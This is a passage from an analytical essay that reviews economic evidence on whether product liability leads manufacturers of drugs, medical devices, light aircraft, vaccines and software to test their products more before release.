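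Even if the estimate is right, it reflects maintenance. Guajardo and colleagues say their results fit more frequent scheduled maintenance and better care at each visit. They could hardly have detected an effect of testing before sale, because they compare engines of the same model, and a better-tested design would last longer under both types of contract. The original data included four other models whose engines were all on performance-based contracts. If Rolls-Royce expected to use only these contracts when it developed those models, it had a strong reason to test them harder before launch. But the researchers had to leave them out because there were no engines on traditional contracts to compare them with.

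## Do drug and device makers test more when liability rises?

Outsiders rarely see how long Rolls-Royce or General Motors tests a new design. Drug and medical device makers reveal more, because they must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling most risky products in the United States, and each application leaves a dated record. But the law already requires many of these firms to run clinical trials, so lawsuits and recalls can only prompt testing beyond that minimum.

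The minimum testing the law requires varies widely between devices. Makers of the riskiest ones, such as pacemakers, must present clinical evidence to get premarket approval. The maker of an X-ray machine or a fetal monitor usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Galasso and Luo count 86,856 new applications under this lighter procedure between 1995 and 2020, and 888 under the stricter one. For about 99 per cent of these applications, therefore, liability could lead makers to test much more than the law requires.

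Liability has less room to increase testing of drugs, because all new drugs need trials anyway. American courts also regard drugs as inherently unsafe and hold makers liable only for failing to disclose known side effects, according to *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014). A drug company can't strengthen a molecule the way the scooter firm could thicken its hinge. If it fears lawsuits, it can write a fuller warning, abandon the drug, or run more trials to find out what it should warn about. Being liable only for known side effects might also make it reluctant to look for new ones.

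### What a late discovery costs

Drug makers have a strong financial reason to find side effects early, even without lawsuits. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2018), in *Unpacking the effects of adverse regulatory events*, studied drugs whose labels changed after launch because of safety problems. On average, these drugs each lost $186 million over the rest of their effective patent life. The firm lost another $383 million to $696 million through a decline in future innovation, which brought the total loss to between $569 million and $882 million.

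On these figures, a longer trial that cut the chance of such a label change by five percentage points would save the firm $28 million to $44 million. That might pay for a moderately large trial, but detecting rare side effects takes an enormous one. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a firm must treat about 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

Lawsuits add to these losses, but probably not by much in a typical year. Helland and colleagues estimate that litigation cost drug companies 2.26 per cent of their sales from 2002 to 2008, a period that includes the huge settlement over the painkiller Vioxx.

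### Bigger research budgets

The best-known evidence that liability encourages research comes from manufacturing in general. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American firms in the 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure liability. At the sample average, liability costs raised the share of resources firms devoted to research and development by 15 per cent. The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs but negative at very high ones.

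The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with courts paying more attention to design defects during that period. But the firms differed in many other ways that could explain the link. For example, a firm that develops many unfamiliar products may spend heavily on research and also pay high premiums because its insurer considers those products risky. Research spending also covers much more than testing.

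Research budgets can be misleading, as a study of drug makers shows. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) compares companies that received an FDA public health advisory, a warning about newly discovered dangers of a drug already on sale, with listed drug makers that had received no such warning. Over a three-year window around each advisory, the warned companies' research spending as a share of total assets rose by 21 per cent relative to the comparison group.

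Most of the extra money went on buying other firms' drugs. The chance that a company bought one rose by 8 percentage points, while the number of new projects it started itself did not change significantly. Krieger and colleagues argue that the company already had a sales force and relationships with doctors in that field, and needed another drug to sell. It therefore bought drugs already in trials for the same diseases. These drugs still had to finish their trials, but the previous owners might have completed them anyway.

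Competitors that were developing drugs in the same field, but had none on the market, started fewer projects and trials there and closed more of their existing projects. Total testing in the field could therefore have fallen even though the company that received the warning increased its research budget.

Akari, Higgins and Chatterjee (2024), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Bathwater*, find that firms responded to safety shocks by spending more on research and on the safety of their existing products, and that firms which did so had fewer such shocks later. Competitors made similar investments, which is hard to reconcile with the retreat Krieger and colleagues found. The two studies may cover different competitors, since those that retreated had no approved drug in the field to protect. Some of the safety spending may well have gone on trials, but such spending covers much else. Both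 studies concern bad news about a product in general, so they can't isolate the effect of liability.

### A national drug maker and one state's courts

Liability for drugs differs between American states, but a drug company, like a carmaker, sells the same product in all of them. In Helland and colleagues' model, it therefore responds to its average liability across the country. If a state with 2 per cent of the market doubled drug makers' liability, a company's total liability would rise by about 2 per cent. At the litigation costs given above, that increase is less than 0.05 per cent of sales, too little for any company to redesign a trial.

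Doctors in that state may react more strongly. A patient injured by a drug can often sue both the maker and the doctor who prescribed it, and the more the maker pays, the less the doctor has to pay. Helland and colleagues therefore predicted that higher liability for drug makers could lead doctors to prescribe more. They measured the makers' liability by whether a state capped punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and which doctors rarely pay.

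In states where doctors and drug makers shared liability, the raw averages show that doctors wrote 7.4 per cent more prescriptions per visit when the makers' liability was high. In states that capped doctors' liability, they wrote 5.2 per cent fewer when the makers' liability was high. With controls for other differences between states, the increase remained but the decrease disappeared.

So stricter liability in one state could lead to more injuries there without making the drug worse or changing its trials. A researcher comparing injury rates between states might wrongly conclude that liability had made drug companies careless.

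### Safer scanners after an overdose scandal

In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT brain scans. The hospital had set the scanner incorrectly. *The New York Times* ran a series of articles on medical radiation, and investigators found more cases at other hospitals. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses the scandal to study how publicity about a danger affects invention.

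They compared eight patent categories for technologies that limit radiation or detect malfunctions with the other categories for diagnostic radiation equipment from 2005 to 2015. After the scandal, patents in the eight safety categories more than doubled relative to the others. The categories in the study averaged about three patents a year each, so the increase probably amounts to a few dozen patents a year. More new radiation devices also reached the market, especially those with prominent safety features.

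Some of the inventions were simple, such as an alert when the operator selects a high dose. Others were more ambitious and used a different method of constructing the image, which needed much less radiation but was slower at first. All of them changed the design, though the makers must also have tested the new features. The original scanners had worked as specified, so a longer test by a careful operator would not have revealed the danger, but a test with ordinary hospital staff might have.

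Liability probably did less than customer demand to make manufacturers invent safer CT scanners. Patients brought a class action against the hospital and GE Healthcare, which made the scanner, but there was no recall, and the FDA concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, while hospitals became more likely to upgrade or replace their CT machines. This suggests that manufacturers were responding to demand from hospitals, though fear of lawsuits may have been one reason hospitals wanted safer scanners.

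### Suppliers who left

Patients sued DuPont over Vitek's jaw implants, although DuPont only supplied a polymer used in them and was in no position to test the implants. It sold the polymer for many industrial uses and told implant makers that they had to judge whether it was safe in the body. Galasso and Luo report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, so DuPont would have had to sell enough for 800 million implants to earn that much in revenue.

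DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Some of the rest required customers to prove they had enough insurance and other assets to cover any claims.

Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a simple model. Suppose that implant makers value a unit of material at anything from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and that the supplier expects to lose *l* in liability on each unit. If making the material costs nothing, the supplier earns most by charging

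price = (1 + *l*) ÷ 2.

Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. With a liability *l* of 0.6, the price rises to 0.8 and only a fifth of them buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover the liability, and the supplier stops selling to them. It can keep inventing new polymers because nearly all of its income comes from other industries.

The patent figures fit this account. After 1990, patents for implants fell by 36 per cent relative to patents for other medical devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. The suppliers' patents for polymers did not decline significantly, even at DuPont. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, and the FDA approved fewer new implants. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the harm from any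 injuries those devices might have caused.

None of this suggests that anyone tested the implants more thoroughly. Some manufacturers had to find replacement materials, which witnesses told the US Senate was extremely expensive. A heart-valve maker that changed its polymer presumably had to test the new one, so the lawsuits may have caused some extra testing, but only to make an existing valve as well tested as it had been before.

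Companies have also left risky fields because they feared being sued over their own products. Viscusi cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report that found the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in developing new contraceptives, partly because of rising liability costs.

### Waiting for the lawsuits to end

The implant lawsuits hit a supplier, but most product liability suits hit the firm that designed and tested the device. Galasso and Luo (2026) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. They looked at 37 large groups of similar lawsuits that federal courts had combined for pre-trial proceedings, which included 215,483 cases against 16 of the firms.

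While the lawsuits were under way, typically for about seven years, the sued firms were about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the affected category. Without litigation, a firm in one of these categories had a 37 per cent chance of filing at least one application in a given year, so the chance fell to about 22 per cent. The drop was about half as large for other firms in the category, and there was no drop in other categories.

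Galasso and Luo give several reasons to doubt that longer testing explains the longer gap between products. Applications dropped soon after the lawsuits began and stayed down until the lawsuits ended, however long they lasted. Applications returned to normal from about the second year afterwards. If extra testing had caused the delay, its length should have depended on the device and not on the court's timetable. The FDA took no longer than usual to approve the applications that firms did submit. Lawyers also advise firms to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because a claimant can present the new design as proof that the old one was defective.

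The sued firms continued to do safety research. Galasso and Luo searched patents for words such as "safe", "failure" and "error", and found that these firms filed more safety patents during the lawsuits, but not afterwards. Devices introduced during or after the litigation also had fewer reported problems, and a smaller share of the reports involved death or injury. But Galasso and Luo had no figures on how often doctors used each device, and a rarely used device can have few reports even if it is dangerous. If the devices did become safer, better designs and more testing could both have contributed.

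Liability also depends on whether anyone notices the harm. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device send some reports of malfunctions and injuries to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Firms with more published reports were more likely to face lawsuits, but unpublished reports made no difference. A maker that can keep its problems out of the public database therefore has less reason to fear lawsuits, or to pay for tests that would have prevented those problems.

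### Six weeks lost after a recall

Recalls delay new devices too. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, matched American device recalls from 2003 to 2015 with later applications for new products. Firms took longer to bring out another product of the same type after recalling one, while competitors brought out minor innovations sooner. For example, Guidant recalled several of its implantable defibrillators in 2005 after patients died. It did not submit another new defibrillator to the FDA for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession.

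*Product Recalls and New Product Development*, a study of the same industry, finds a much shorter average delay of up to 43 days per recall, at a cost of more than $10 million in lost revenue. The delay is a more direct clue about testing than a patent count, since six extra weeks of testing would also push back a launch by about six weeks.

But if firms had used the delay for useful tests, their next products should have had fewer quality problems, and the study found no evidence of this. It concludes that the recall probably distracted the firm, for example by diverting engineers to repair work. Some of the delay could still have gone on testing that found nothing, or on problems too rare to show up in the quality data. Broad and publicly listed firms launched new products more than two weeks earlier when their competitors had unusually many recalls. They may have spent less time on testing,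 but the study found no evidence that faster launches led to worse products.

### When regulators demand the trials

Harm after sale has affected testing more clearly when regulators responded by changing the legal minimum. When the problems with jaw and breast implants emerged, both products were in the FDA's middle risk class, where makers did not have to meet its strict requirements for proving safety and effectiveness. The FDA moved breast implants into the highest class in 1988 and called for full applications from their makers in 1991. Galasso and Luo report that it reclassified jaw implants in 1993 but did not demand applications until 1998, eight years after lawsuits had bankrupted Vitek and removed its dangerous implant from the market.

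Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, led to a broader change. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. In 2004 a second Merck trial, meant to show that Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. Merck then withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

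Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Before then, once a drug was on sale, the FDA could usually only ask the company to promise further studies, and many companies were slow to finish them. The Act allowed the FDA to order studies and trials when a safety concern arose after approval, and to fine companies that did not comply. It also required companies to register most trials and publish summary results. The power to order studies mainly increased testing after release. It might even encourage the FDA to approve some drugs on less evidence, since the agency can now require the rest later.

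The lawsuits over Vioxx played a secondary part in the Act's passage. Tens of thousands of people sued Merck, and in 2005 lawyers obtained a memo showing that the published report of the first clinical trial had left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. The lawsuits and the memo helped keep drug safety in the news while Congress considered what to do. But Merck's own clinical trial had already exposed the danger, and the Senate held a hearing within two months of the withdrawal. Merck agreed to its $4.85 billion settlement in November 2007, after the Act had become law.

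Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, did lead to more trials of diabetes drugs before sale. The FDA had approved these drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar, although heart disease is a leading cause of death among people with diabetes. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and estimated that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 per cent, with a wide margin of error from 3 to 98 per cent.

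A lawsuit over a different drug helped make this analysis of rosiglitazone possible. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable results about an antidepressant. The company settled and agreed to publish its trial results in an online register, where Nissen and Wolski found many of the trials they used. Most of the injury suits over rosiglitazone came after their analysis.

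In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance on heart risk for all new drugs for type 2 diabetes. Makers had to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking the drug with the rate in a control group. If the ratio of the two rates is 1, the drug makes no difference to the risk. Because a trial can only estimate the ratio, the FDA looked at the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. If this was above 1.8, the company needed more evidence before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could usually sell the drug but had to run another trial afterwards. If it was below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial.

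These limits determine how large the trials must be. If a drug really has no effect on heart risk and the two groups are the same size, a company has a 90 per cent chance of getting below a limit R once the trial has recorded about

42 ÷ (ln R)² events.

A company needs about 120 events to meet the limit of 1.8 and about 610 to meet the limit of 1.3. If 2 per cent of patients have such an event each year, it must follow about 6,000 patients for a year to meet the first limit and about 30,000 to meet the second. A trial that only has to show lower blood sugar needs only a few hundred patients for six months. None of the studies of lawsuits and recalls found an increase in testing nearly as large.

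The danger that prompted the rule may have been smaller than it first seemed. A later review of a large rosiglitazone trial did not confirm the increase in heart attacks, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013. Companies developing other diabetes drugs still had to meet the limits of 1.8 and 1.3, which the FDA did not begin to replace until 2020.

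## What happens to safety when liability is removed?

Diabetes drug trials grew because a regulator demanded them, so they provide little evidence about what lawsuits add. Cases where liability was removed offer a more direct test. If the threat of damages makes manufacturers test more, their products should become more dangerous once a law or court ruling removes that threat. American legislators and judges have removed much of it for old light aircraft, childhood vaccines, some medical devices and generic drugs, and many states have limited damages more generally.

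### Old aircraft and careful pilots

Until 1994, someone hurt in a light aircraft could sue its maker however old the plane was, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended makers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. About two-thirds of the fleet was already that old. Lawsuits fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes for fear of lawsuits, soon started again.

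Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared accidents in planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the Act. After allowing for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture, they found that losing the right to sue cut the chance of an accident by 11 per cent, from 0.74 to about 0.66 per cent a year. The reduction was almost the same when they included only planes that turned 18 after the Act passed. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987 and, as expected, found no effect. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a reduction of about 15 per cent, but this was too imprecise to be statistically significant. In the version published in 2012, the main reduction is 13.6 per cent, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution.

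Accidents probably fell because owners and pilots who could no longer collect damages took more care. They flew far less at night, retired old planes sooner, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. The evidence that they flew fewer hours overall is weak, partly because the figures on flying cover only two years after the Act.

The result does not measure any effect on testing before sale, because the makers had designed and tested these planes at least 18 years earlier. Helland and Tabarrok chose the Act because it let them study owners while the makers' work stayed fixed. An effect on testing could appear only in planes designed after 1994, and it would probably be small. If a maker expects the same damages in each of a new plane's 40 years of service and discounts future costs at 7 per cent a year, the Act removes about a quarter of the present value of those damages. It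 weakens the incentive to simulate 30 years of metal fatigue much more than the incentive to test how the plane stalls.

Liability can also affect safety through the age of the fleet. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that makers' liability costs rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new light aircraft by 90 per cent. The recession of the early 1980s probably contributed to the fall. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Flying could therefore have become more dangerous even if makers had tested new models more thoroughly, because so few people bought them.

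### Vaccines and the compensation fund

Vaccine makers faced an even steeper rise in lawsuits. Families filed an average of two suits a year over the DPT (diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus) vaccine from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, according to figures from the economist Richard Manning that Polinsky and Shavell cite. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families must now claim first from a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose. They can reject the fund's decision and sue, but on narrower grounds, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled out suits over a vaccine's design. According to *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010), Congress acted partly because it thought that makers could do little to improve vaccines in response to lawsuits and that the suits might make vaccines scarce or expensive.

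The Act covered the main childhood vaccines together, leaving no obvious comparison group. A simple before-and-after comparison does not suggest that makers became complacent. The DPT vaccine stayed essentially the same through the years of heaviest litigation. A version with fewer side effects, which uses purified parts of the whooping cough bacterium, reached American toddlers in 1991 and infants in 1996, after the makers had gained protection from liability. But Japan had used such vaccines since 1981, so the Act may have had little to do with the change.

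Rotavirus vaccines provide better evidence about testing before sale. In 1999 Wyeth withdrew the first one, RotaShield, after doctors linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000, a risk too rare for its trials to establish. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline then each tested a new rotavirus vaccine in trials with more than 60,000 infants before American regulators approved it. American lawsuits were probably not the main reason for such large trials, because the fund had covered rotavirus vaccines since 1998. Regulators wanted evidence that the new vaccines did not carry the same risk, and a second withdrawal could have destroyed the market. This is only one case, but it suggests that the need for approval and the fear of withdrawal can lead manufacturers to test extensively even when they face little risk of paying damages.

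### Approved devices and generic drugs

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation, and he sued its maker, Medtronic. The Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic in 2008 by eight votes to one, holding that if the FDA has given a device premarket approval, patients cannot bring state-law claims that would require more of the maker than the FDA did. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists negligent testing among the blocked claims. So a patient can no longer win damages by arguing that the maker of such a device should have run a longer trial than the FDA required.

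Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, compared device categories with high and low liability risk. After the ruling, approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to the low-risk ones. Roughly the reverse happened when patients sued device makers, who then applied to launch fewer products. Each device still needed clinical evidence for approval, so the ruling may even have increased the total amount of testing while giving makers less reason to exceed the minimum for any one device.

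Approvals don't show whether patients were safer. Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they used devices, which is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. A change in injuries after 2008 could therefore be due to different treatment rather than different devices.

*Riegel* is also a poor guide to the effects of removing liability elsewhere. It protects only devices that have passed the FDA's strictest procedure, where lawsuits had the least to add to testing. Patients can still sue over the far more numerous devices that reach the market through the lighter procedure. Anyone who cites *Riegel* to support a liability shield for another industry, such as those proposed for AI developers, would need to show that a regulator there requires comparable tests.

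*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) blocked a different group of claims. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original, so the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue a generic maker under state law for failing to add a warning. They can still sue the maker of the brand-name drug over its warnings, so two companies can sell the same molecule under different liability rules. Comparing them can show how liability affects monitoring for side effects after sale, but not how it affects testing before release. Generic makers already did little safety testing before *Mensing* removed a reason to do it, because they have to show that their version delivers the drug into the bloodstream as the original does and don't repeat the original safety trials.

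### State limits on damages

Most of the limits that states have placed on damages date from the mid-1980s onwards, after a sharp rise in insurance premiums. Some states capped payments for pain and suffering. Others required stronger evidence for punitive damages or narrowed product liability itself. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, used the differences between states to estimate how these reforms affected accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, from 1981 to 2000. In simplified form, their equation is

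log of death rate = effects of reforms + state's usual level + national change that year + controls,

where the controls include income, age and alcohol consumption.

Rubin and Shepherd concluded that the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Viscusi relies on this study to argue that lower liability costs make people safer. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that, after adjusting for the control variables, death rates in all states would have moved in parallel without the reforms. When Rubin and Shepherd let each state follow its own long-term trend, most of the effects disappeared.

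| Reform | Change in death rate, main version | Deaths, 1981–2000 | Change in death rate, with state trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on pain-and-suffering damages | −3.5% | −5,242 | −2.2% (weak) |
| Stronger evidence for punitive damages | −2.6% | −11,798 | +0.9% (not significant) |
| Narrower product liability | −3.8% | −16,841 | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Limits on interest before judgment | −4.9% | −9,060 | −1.7% (not significant) |
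| Deducting the victim's insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +14,160 | +3.6% |
| Telling the jury about those payments | +2.4% | +4,468 | −1.2% (not significant) |

Controlling for state trends reduces the estimated benefit of narrower product liability from almost 17,000 lives saved to none. This does not prove that the reform was useless, because controlling for trends can hide a real effect that builds up slowly. But a simpler comparison doesn't support a benefit either. In the typical state that narrowed product liability, the death rate was falling before the reform and rose by about 1 per cent afterwards. The only clearly significant effect that remains after controlling for these trends is a rise in deaths when courts deduct the victim's insurance payments from damages, which can leave the injurer paying nothing.

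The size of the original estimate is also hard to explain. Falls, poisonings and drownings make up about half of the deaths, and many of them involve no defective product. If defective products played a part in one death in ten, safer products would have to prevent 38 per cent of those deaths to reduce the total by 3.8 per cent. Rubin and Shepherd suggest instead that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper and attract more doctors. More emergency doctors could well save lives, but that would mainly be an effect of limits on malpractice suits. States often passed several reforms together, so the study can't easily separate their effects.

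Rubin and Shepherd found the opposite for road deaths. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006) estimates that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 led to about 7,500 more road deaths overall, although narrowing product liability reduced deaths. Requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages was associated with more deaths on the road and fewer elsewhere. A reform could affect drivers and doctors differently, but these opposite results make it harder to treat either figure as a measure of how careful manufacturers are.

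A limit on one defendant's liability can also increase another's. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all the damages from any one of the parties responsible, so lawyers often pursue whoever has the most money. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell in states that changed this rule, they think because those who might cause accidents took more care. Rubin and Shepherd found that the same reform had no significant effect on accidental deaths other than those on the road. If Carvell and colleagues are right, changing how liability is divided can improve safety even when victims collect less.

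None of these state studies can say much about testing, because manufacturers sell the same products nationwide.

### Are customers and regulators enough?

In 2010 Polinsky and Shavell used evidence of this kind, and studies of periods when liability was rising, to question whether product liability is worth its cost. A firm that sells a dangerous product may lose customers, and it often has to meet safety regulations. Carmakers, for example, started fitting electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, before any rule required it, because buyers wanted it. On this view, liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already bring about. Polinsky and Shavell weigh that added safety against legal costs of more than a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

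They accept that liability sometimes leads to safety improvements that buyers and regulators do not demand. For example, both may overlook the value of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, and the fear of a lawsuit might persuade the maker to fit one. But they expect this to happen less often with widely sold products, because journalists and regulators pay more attention to a popular car than to a heater from a small local firm.

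Their main evidence comes from three industries in which liability grew quickly. Light-aircraft makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, yet the fatal accident rate fell more slowly after 1970 than before. This may be because the easiest improvements came first. John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on American road deaths from 1950 to 1988, and the DPT vaccine did not change as lawsuits multiplied.

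Goldberg and Zipursky object that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. Flying safely is so basic to what a plane does that its maker would work hard to prevent crashes even without lawsuits, and biology limits how far a company can redesign a vaccine. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, answer that makers can strengthen an airframe, add backup systems or use an inactivated virus. They are right that these products can be improved. But when they suggest another product the aircraft results might apply to, they choose a gas cooker that must meet rigorous safety rules and whose buyers understand the risks well. Many products, including the electric scooter, don't fit that description.

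A more serious objection is that none of these studies covers a time or place without liability. Before strict liability spread in the 1960s and 1970s, victims could already sue a careless manufacturer for negligence. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that the studies therefore measure only the added effect of strict liability. Polinsky and Shavell reply that if negligence liability had been making firms take precautions, strict liability should have made them take more, and accidents should have fallen.

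That reply works only if courts had been overlooking worthwhile precautions under the negligence rule. In the textbook model, a well-informed court treats a firm as negligent unless it takes every precaution that is worth its cost, so the firm takes them all and strict liability adds nothing. Removing both rules could still make products much more dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts do miss some precautions, such as the right speed for cooling a glass bottle to keep it from cracking later. This is plausible, and a court could also easily miss how long a hidden endurance test should run. But lawsuits multiplied while the rule was changing, and a ninefold rise in costs should have made firms more afraid of even a negligence rule. The studies therefore provide some evidence that adding liability does not have a large effect, but almost none about what would happen without any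 liability.

The two sides also disagree about whether customers and regulators would put the same pressure on manufacturers without lawsuits. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that litigation can uncover the facts behind a news story or an investigation. They say Firestone's defective tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Polinsky and Shavell respond that if lawsuits were an important source of information, accident rates should have fallen as the number of suits grew.

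Both sides cite Graham's five case studies of vehicle safety, including the Pinto. He found that liability contributed to most of the improvements and hastened some, which supports Goldberg and Zipursky, but that it wasn't necessary for any of them, which supports Polinsky and Shavell. Hastening a repair by two years could save many lives even if the carmaker would have made it eventually. But the cases mostly concern faults in vehicles already on the road, so they show how firms respond to a known danger rather than how hard they looked for it before launch.

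Interviews offer more direct evidence of whether liability affects testing. Goldberg and Zipursky cite Eads and Reuter's finding that liability influenced design decisions at large firms more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave designers no clear direction. Polinsky and Shavell exclude such evidence because it does not measure accidents. They add that two company surveys by the Conference Board, a business research group, reached markedly different results in 1986 and 1987. Excluding this evidence is reasonable if the aim is to count injuries. But even an unreliable account of what engineers do may reveal more about testing than accident rates, which also depend on pilots, doctors and the age of the fleet.

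On balance, the evidence supports Polinsky and Shavell for products that a regulator must approve and whose dangers attract close attention. Vaccine makers ran very large trials even though they faced little threat of American damages. Light aircraft had fewer accidents after their makers' liability ended, though the improvement was due to owners. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for products that need no approval, where a firm decides how much to test and customers can't see the result.

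Polinsky and Shavell think liability is more useful for products with limited sales, because few journalists or regulators watch them. But a small heater company may go bankrupt before it has paid its victims, so the threat of damages may be weakest for the companies that face the least other pressure to make safe products. Compulsory insurance would help only if the insurer charged more for an untested heater.

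### When the victim is not the buyer

Polinsky and Shavell themselves make a stronger case for liability to strangers than to customers. Strangers include fishermen harmed by an oil spill or people living beside a chemical factory that explodes. They were never customers, so the firm does not lose their business by hurting them.

In the earlier example, a $3 million test cuts the chance of a $100 million defect from 10 to 4 per cent. Informed buyers will pay $6 million more for the tested product if they bear all the harm. If $60 million of the harm falls on pedestrians instead, buyers will pay only $2.4 million more, and the firm skips the test. Liability to the pedestrians makes the test worth another $3.6 million to the firm, which is enough to justify running it.

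Viscusi describes how buyers may come to care about strangers' safety. A driver who has to pay for hitting a pedestrian will pay more for better brakes. This incentive is weaker if the driver has little money or has insurance whose price does not depend on the brakes. It fails if the court blames the manufacturer for the defect but the law protects the manufacturer from the claim.

The natural experiments offer little evidence about strangers. The 1994 aircraft law made an exception for people who were not aboard, so someone hit by a falling plane can still sue its maker no matter how old the plane is. The measures on vaccines, devices and generic drugs mostly concern people who use the products. State limits on damages do affect strangers, and the estimated increase in road deaths fits the idea that strangers lose most when liability shrinks. But Rubin and Shepherd suggest that this increase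 may come partly from changes in car insurance, which affect how people drive. For products that mainly endanger strangers, the claim that liability makes firms test more and the claim that they would test just as much without it both still rest on theory, and the theory behind the second claim is much weaker.

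## Does being able to patch software reduce testing before release?

Software licences have long given vendors much of the protection that Congress gave the makers of old aircraft by statute. The licences usually disclaim or cap liability for defects, and customers have to accept these terms to use the program. Vendors can also fix defects unusually cheaply, because once they have written a patch, sending it to another million users costs almost nothing.

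For the scooter firm, the expected cost of fitting new hinges was not far below the $200,000 price of the longer test. If the firm could instead fix the problem by remotely lowering the scooters' top speed, for $50,000 in total, the expected cost would fall to $5,000 and the test would look like a waste of money. If the substitution effect is strong for any product, it should be strong for software.

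### Sell first, fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a vendor that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Waiting gives the vendor time to remove bugs but delays sales. The delay costs more in a larger market, while a patch costs the same however many people use it, so a vendor with many potential customers has a reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch later. At comparable costs, a software monopolist in the model releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but spends more on support after the sale.

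In the model of physical goods, market size has no effect on quality. That makes sense for improvements that add to the cost of each unit, such as a thicker hinge, but not for testing, whose cost doesn't depend on sales. The difference between software and other products may therefore be smaller for testing than for quality in general.

The model's other result seems to point the opposite way. Although patching encourages early release, the monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In an invented example, one more month of testing would cost a vendor $1 million and prevent bugs that would do $6 million of damage. During that month, customers would go without use worth $10 million, for which they would have paid the vendor $4 million. Waiting would cost society $11 million and save $6 million, so society would be better off if the program were released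 now. But if buyers would pay $6 million less for the buggier program, the vendor would lose only $5 million by waiting and save $6 million, so it would keep testing.

The vendor tests too much in this example only because it bears all the damage. If customers can't tell how buggy the program is and the licence rules out compensation, the vendor might bear only $2 million of the damage and release at once. That would be best for society if the total damage was $6 million. If the bugs also let criminals steal data about people who never used the program, and the total rose to $15 million, the extra month of testing would be better for society, but the vendor would still skip it.

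Competition makes early release more attractive. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second firm to the model. The firm whose product customers value more always enters the market sooner than a monopolist would. Its program has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patches. Buggy early releases therefore don't prove that a vendor is careless or that its customers are unhappy with the trade-off.

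### When the vendor runs the program itself

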